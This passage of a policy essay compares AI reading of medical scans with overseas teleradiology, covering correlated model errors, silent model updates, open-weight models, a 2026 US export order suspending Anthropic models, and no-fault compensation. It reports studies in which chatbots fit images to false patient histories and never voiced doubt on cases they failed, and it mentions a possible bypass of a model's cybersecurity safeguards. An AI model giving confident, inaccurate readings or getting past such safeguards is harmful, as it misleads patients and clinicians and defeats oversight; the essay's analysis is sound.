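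Radiologists can make correlated errors too, since one who is tired or badly trained may miss the same thing all night. But Levy and Yu put a full-time American radiologist's workload at about 13,000 cases a year, which limits how many patients one radiologist's errors can affect. The same fault in a widely used model could affect about 13,000 patients in a day.

### Does a second model help?

A hospital might try to reproduce the morning read by running another company's model on the same scans. How well that works depends on a different correlation, the one between two readers of the same scan.

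AI models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select that model's answer.

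The closest evidence for scans comes from Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026, *ClinEdge*), who gave 32 difficult cases, nearly all with images, to seven AI systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. All seven failed the same 11 cases, and on one hip X-ray they all missed a second fracture. The systems' pass or fail results matched 74.4% of the time, modestly more than the 66.8% expected if they had failed independently. No doctors took the test, so it does not show whether a second radiologist would have caught the fracture.

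Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, warns that findings of shared errors between AI models depend on what the researcher assumes independent readers would do. Some wrong answers are tempting to everyone, and some scans are hard for everyone. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that lesions radiologists find difficult on mammograms are also difficult for AI. In the 2005 audit of British MRI reports, two of the four expert reviewers missed the same slipped disc that the hospital's radiologist had missed. Human second reads were therefore never fully independent, but the evidence suggests that a second AI model is a weaker check than one might expect from a different brand.

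Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, defend the use of one shared algorithm, mostly in hiring. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten candidates are left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. This argument does not apply to radiology, because the number of correct diagnoses is not fixed. If the software misses a bleed in Leeds, a hospital in Bristol is no more likely to catch one.

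Their other argument does carry over. A fault in a single algorithm may be easier to detect and remove than faults scattered among many. A developer that discovers its software misses small bleeds on one make of scanner can correct every hospital's copy, whereas a hundred radiologists with different weaknesses each need separate help. But somebody has to collect the errors from many hospitals first, because a hospital that sees two odd misses in a year cannot recognise a pattern that would be obvious across 500.

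### Patients who hold the scan themselves

A hospital chose the nighthawk reader and also controlled the images and clinical details the reader had to work with.

Sharma and colleagues tested the systems through their consumer interfaces because patients, families and junior clinicians use them that way. In one case, they paired an image with a patient history that contradicted it. All seven systems picked the correct answer from the list, but three had misread the image, either by fitting it to the false history or by not analysing it independently. Another case had no image and described alarming symptoms along with a harmless explanation for them, but six of the seven systems recommended tests for serious disease. No system expressed doubt about any case it failed.

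The cases were deliberately hard, so these error rates do not reflect everyday practice, and the researchers may offer paid evaluations that use their unpublished cases. Still, the two cases suggest that when a person without medical training goes straight to a chatbot and describes her symptoms inaccurately, nobody is there to notice that her description does not match the image.

For many people, though, the alternative to a chatbot is having no one read their scan. Levy and Yu counted 5,500 active radiologists in India in 2005 for a population of 1.08 billion. A rule that allowed AI readings only through a hospital could take the service away from the people who most need it. This is a strong argument for letting them use it, but someone should still be answerable when it goes wrong. A developer could take over part of the hospital's job by asking for any existing report, refusing to interpret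 poor images and directing users to a local doctor.

Hospital AI still has an institutional buyer, so this difference should matter much less in hospitals. The exception is when a doctor uploads a scan to a general chatbot without telling the hospital. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), a test of general-purpose AI on radiology cases, reports evidence that clinical use of such systems is growing without institutional oversight.

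### A different reader by morning

A hospital can expect a radiologist to perform much the same a month after approval, although skills fade and the British register shows how long a record can stay out of date. But a developer can replace an AI model overnight, leaving the hospital with local test results for software it no longer uses.

Sharma and colleagues found that the same system sometimes gave materially different answers to the same case on different dates. Either the company had changed the system in between or its answers vary by chance, and a user cannot tell which. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* proposes auditing doctors and AI on the same cases to see where their errors overlap, and acknowledges that repeating the audit after each change will be hardest where vendors update often.

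Updates also complicate lawsuits. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, the algorithm that causes harm often differs from the one the manufacturer released, and a hospital that customised it may share the liability. A radiologist who misread a scan two years ago can usually still give evidence, but nobody can rerun an old model unless the developer has kept it. Hospitals should therefore require developers by contract to keep old versions.

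Hospitals can reduce the problem by buying a fixed version and deciding for themselves when to change it. Since December 2022, American law has also let the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with a medical device, so the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. However, a fixed version keeps its known faults until someone updates it, and frequent updates let a developer correct errors quickly. A person using a chatbot at home generally can't choose which version they use or when it changes.

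### Models that nobody can withdraw

Nighthawk knew every hospital whose scans it read, but an AI developer may not know who uses its model. The Chinese developer Moonshot made the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model public on 4 November 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026). Anyone with suitable computers can now run the model without Moonshot knowing.

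If someone finds a dangerous fault in an open-weight model, its developer can publish a warning and a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install them. A regulator can order the developer to stop distributing the weights, but this does not affect copies already downloaded. Others can also alter the model. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can adapt a general-purpose model by training it further without knowing how its builders made it, and that the builders need not know what the adapters are doing.

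Suppose a start-up in Jakarta adapts an open-weight model to read chest X-rays and publishes the result, and a clinic in Nairobi downloads it. The software then misses a case of tuberculosis. The original model's developer did not know about the start-up or the clinic, and the start-up did not know about the clinic. Of the three, only the clinic is certain to be in the same country as the patient.

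Singapore made the clinic answer for readings of X-rays sent to Bangalore, and the same rule still works for an AI model whose developer nobody can find. Open weights also remove some other difficulties, because the software stays the same until the clinic changes it and a health ministry can test it without asking permission. But a small clinic may lack the staff to test a model properly, and the rule does not protect someone who runs the model at home and asks it about their own X-ray. Testing before publication matters more for open-weight models than for models the developer hosts, because a developer cannot take published weights back.

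### The developer's own government

The countries where nighthawk readers worked had little effect on the trade beyond issuing visas. India had the best reason to interfere, because it was adding only 256 radiologists a year with the qualifications that foreign clients recognised, and its own hospitals were short of them. Levy and Yu thought Indians might object to these doctors serving foreign patients, but they describe no government attempt to stop it. If Switzerland had restricted the work, Nighthawk could probably have moved its readers to Sydney.

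An American order in June 2026 showed how much an AI developer's position can differ from a radiologist's. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers, Americans included. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reports that Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions".

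Anthropic said the government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable's use for some cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic called the issue narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government had not published the order. The government ended the order on 30 June, and access began returning the next day, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

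A Portuguese hospital that relied on Fable would have lost it for nearly three weeks, although no Portuguese authority had objected. The place-of-patient rule cannot stop a provider's government from suspending the service. The damage in June was limited because Anthropic's other models stayed available, and a hospital with a tested fallback could have kept working. A hospital running an open-weight model on its own machines would not have needed a fallback, since no order to the developer could have disabled its copy.

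A developer's government can also defend it against foreign regulators by threatening trade restrictions, which no government did for Nighthawk. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and rules that the administration considered unfair to American technology companies. That August he threatened countries that kept such rules with further tariffs and restrictions on exports of American chips. A European regulator that wants to fine an American AI developer may therefore have to consider what tariffs would cost European carmakers.

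The effect of this pressure on European AI policy is harder to judge. The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, but European companies had also asked for a delay, so the postponement is weak evidence that American threats worked.

Control by the home government can also protect people abroad. That government is best able to make a developer act at once, and if the weakness in Fable was serious, foreign users were safer while the model was offline. But the order was meant to keep foreigners from using the models, so any benefit to them was incidental. A home government might just as easily leave online a model that harmed only people abroad.

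### Fewer providers to watch

AI could be easier to supervise than doctors because many hospitals can use the same model. Medical boards have to keep a separate file on each doctor, whereas one examination of an AI model covers every hospital that uses that version. An examiner can also test a model on the same scan a hundred times, then change one detail and test it again, which would be impractical with a radiologist.

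The June order supports this view, since one letter to one company stopped two models worldwide. But the letter came from the government with the most power over Anthropic. A health ministry in Nairobi could also write to a single company, but that company might not reply. A large developer has more bargaining power with a regulator than a single radiologist has with a state board, because it has lawyers and customers who would miss its product.

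The argument is strongest for a few general-purpose models that their developers host. It is weaker for specialised medical software, which many smaller companies sell, and for open-weight models that others have altered.

### Is a medical device the better comparison?

In some ways an AI system is more like a scanner than a radiologist. Neither has a career to lose, and a design fault in one affects every copy of the same model. Device regulators test the design, track faults after sale and recall faulty products. Their rules already cover manufacturers abroad, although foreign inspections work less well for software that never passes through customs.

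This suits software that does one job. Wang and colleagues explain that evaluators can test such a system against a clear target, within a defined range of uses, and others can repeat the test. A program that looks for bleeds on CT scans meets all three conditions. A general-purpose model has no single task to test, and developers' tests often differ greatly from how people use it. Rules for the model itself therefore tend to rely on easily measured things, such as computing power, which is a poor guide to harm. Wang and colleagues recommend regulating particular uses and their effects instead.

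Medicine has long dealt with general-purpose practitioners similarly, by letting each hospital decide what a licensed doctor may do there. Device law is the better guide for the bleed detector, but the teleradiology precedent is therefore more useful for a general-purpose model in a hospital, because it lets an institution that knows its patients decide on each use.

Neither device law nor hospital privileging works well for a chatbot that answers medical questions directly. Device law depends on the purpose the developer states, and there is no hospital to grant privileges. A rule based on use would cover the chatbot when it interprets someone's scan, regardless of its terms of service, but the rule could bind only the developer.

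### Paying injured people without a lawsuit

Some people would still have nobody to sue, or nobody able to pay. Tran describes a scheme that compensated people for serious side effects during the COVID-19 pandemic without proof of fault. It was linked to Covax, the international programme that supplied vaccines to poorer countries. The scheme worked even in places with weak courts, and it spared manufacturers lawsuits around the world that might have slowed supply.

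The nuclear industry's arrangements are more elaborate. The Paris Convention, a 1960 treaty, makes the reactor's operator alone liable, without proof of fault. In the version Tran describes, private insurance covers at least €700 million, the state where the reactor is adds at least €500 million, and the member states together add at least €300 million. Later protocols allow 30 years for personal injury claims, because radiation can take decades to cause illness.

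In both cases the public had a reason to share the cost, since vaccines protected everyone and governments wanted nuclear power. Most AI products lack that justification, which is why Tran objects to public funding. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants governments to make AI companies buy insurance like the nuclear industry's, according to a 2025 *Financial Times* article that Tran cites. That would put the first layer of the cost on the AI industry.

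It is also hard to decide which company should be the equivalent of the reactor operator. A nuclear operator is a large business with a valuable site that cannot move, while the operator of a medical chatbot may be a start-up with a few employees. Making the developer liable instead would make more money available for compensation, but the developer of an open-weight model would have to pay for uses it never knew about. Germany and Austria objected even to the nuclear rule, partly because it let other negligent companies escape liability.

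An AI treaty would also need a different rule on courts, one that lets people claim where they were injured. Nuclear claims go to courts in the country where the accident happened, where many of the victims are likely to live. If an AI treaty copied that rule and treated an error as happening where the developer's computers were, the patient in Lisbon would again have to sue in a Californian court.

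Membership may be the hardest problem. Treaty minimums as high as the Paris Convention's would exclude many poorer countries. The Vienna Convention, the other main nuclear treaty, lets each country set its own limit, which makes it easier to join but could leave victims in some countries with much less compensation. China belongs to neither treaty, and an AI fund without China would have no way to collect from developers like Moonshot.

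A smaller scheme looks more realistic. The EU, or a group of countries with enough customers, could require developers of medical AI to carry insurance for physical injuries, and charge them a levy to cover cases where the developer is bankrupt or unknown. Not every government with an AI industry would have to agree, but the scheme would still miss open-weight developers that sell nothing in those countries.

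A scheme that paid for software errors without proof of fault would also treat similar patients differently. A patient whose bleed the software missed would get compensation, while one whose bleed a radiologist missed would have to prove negligence. Patients would then have a reason to blame the software, and radiologists might support that claim. New Zealand avoids this because its public accident scheme covers treatment injuries regardless of fault, but New Zealanders pay for it through levies and taxes, even when foreign software caused the injury.
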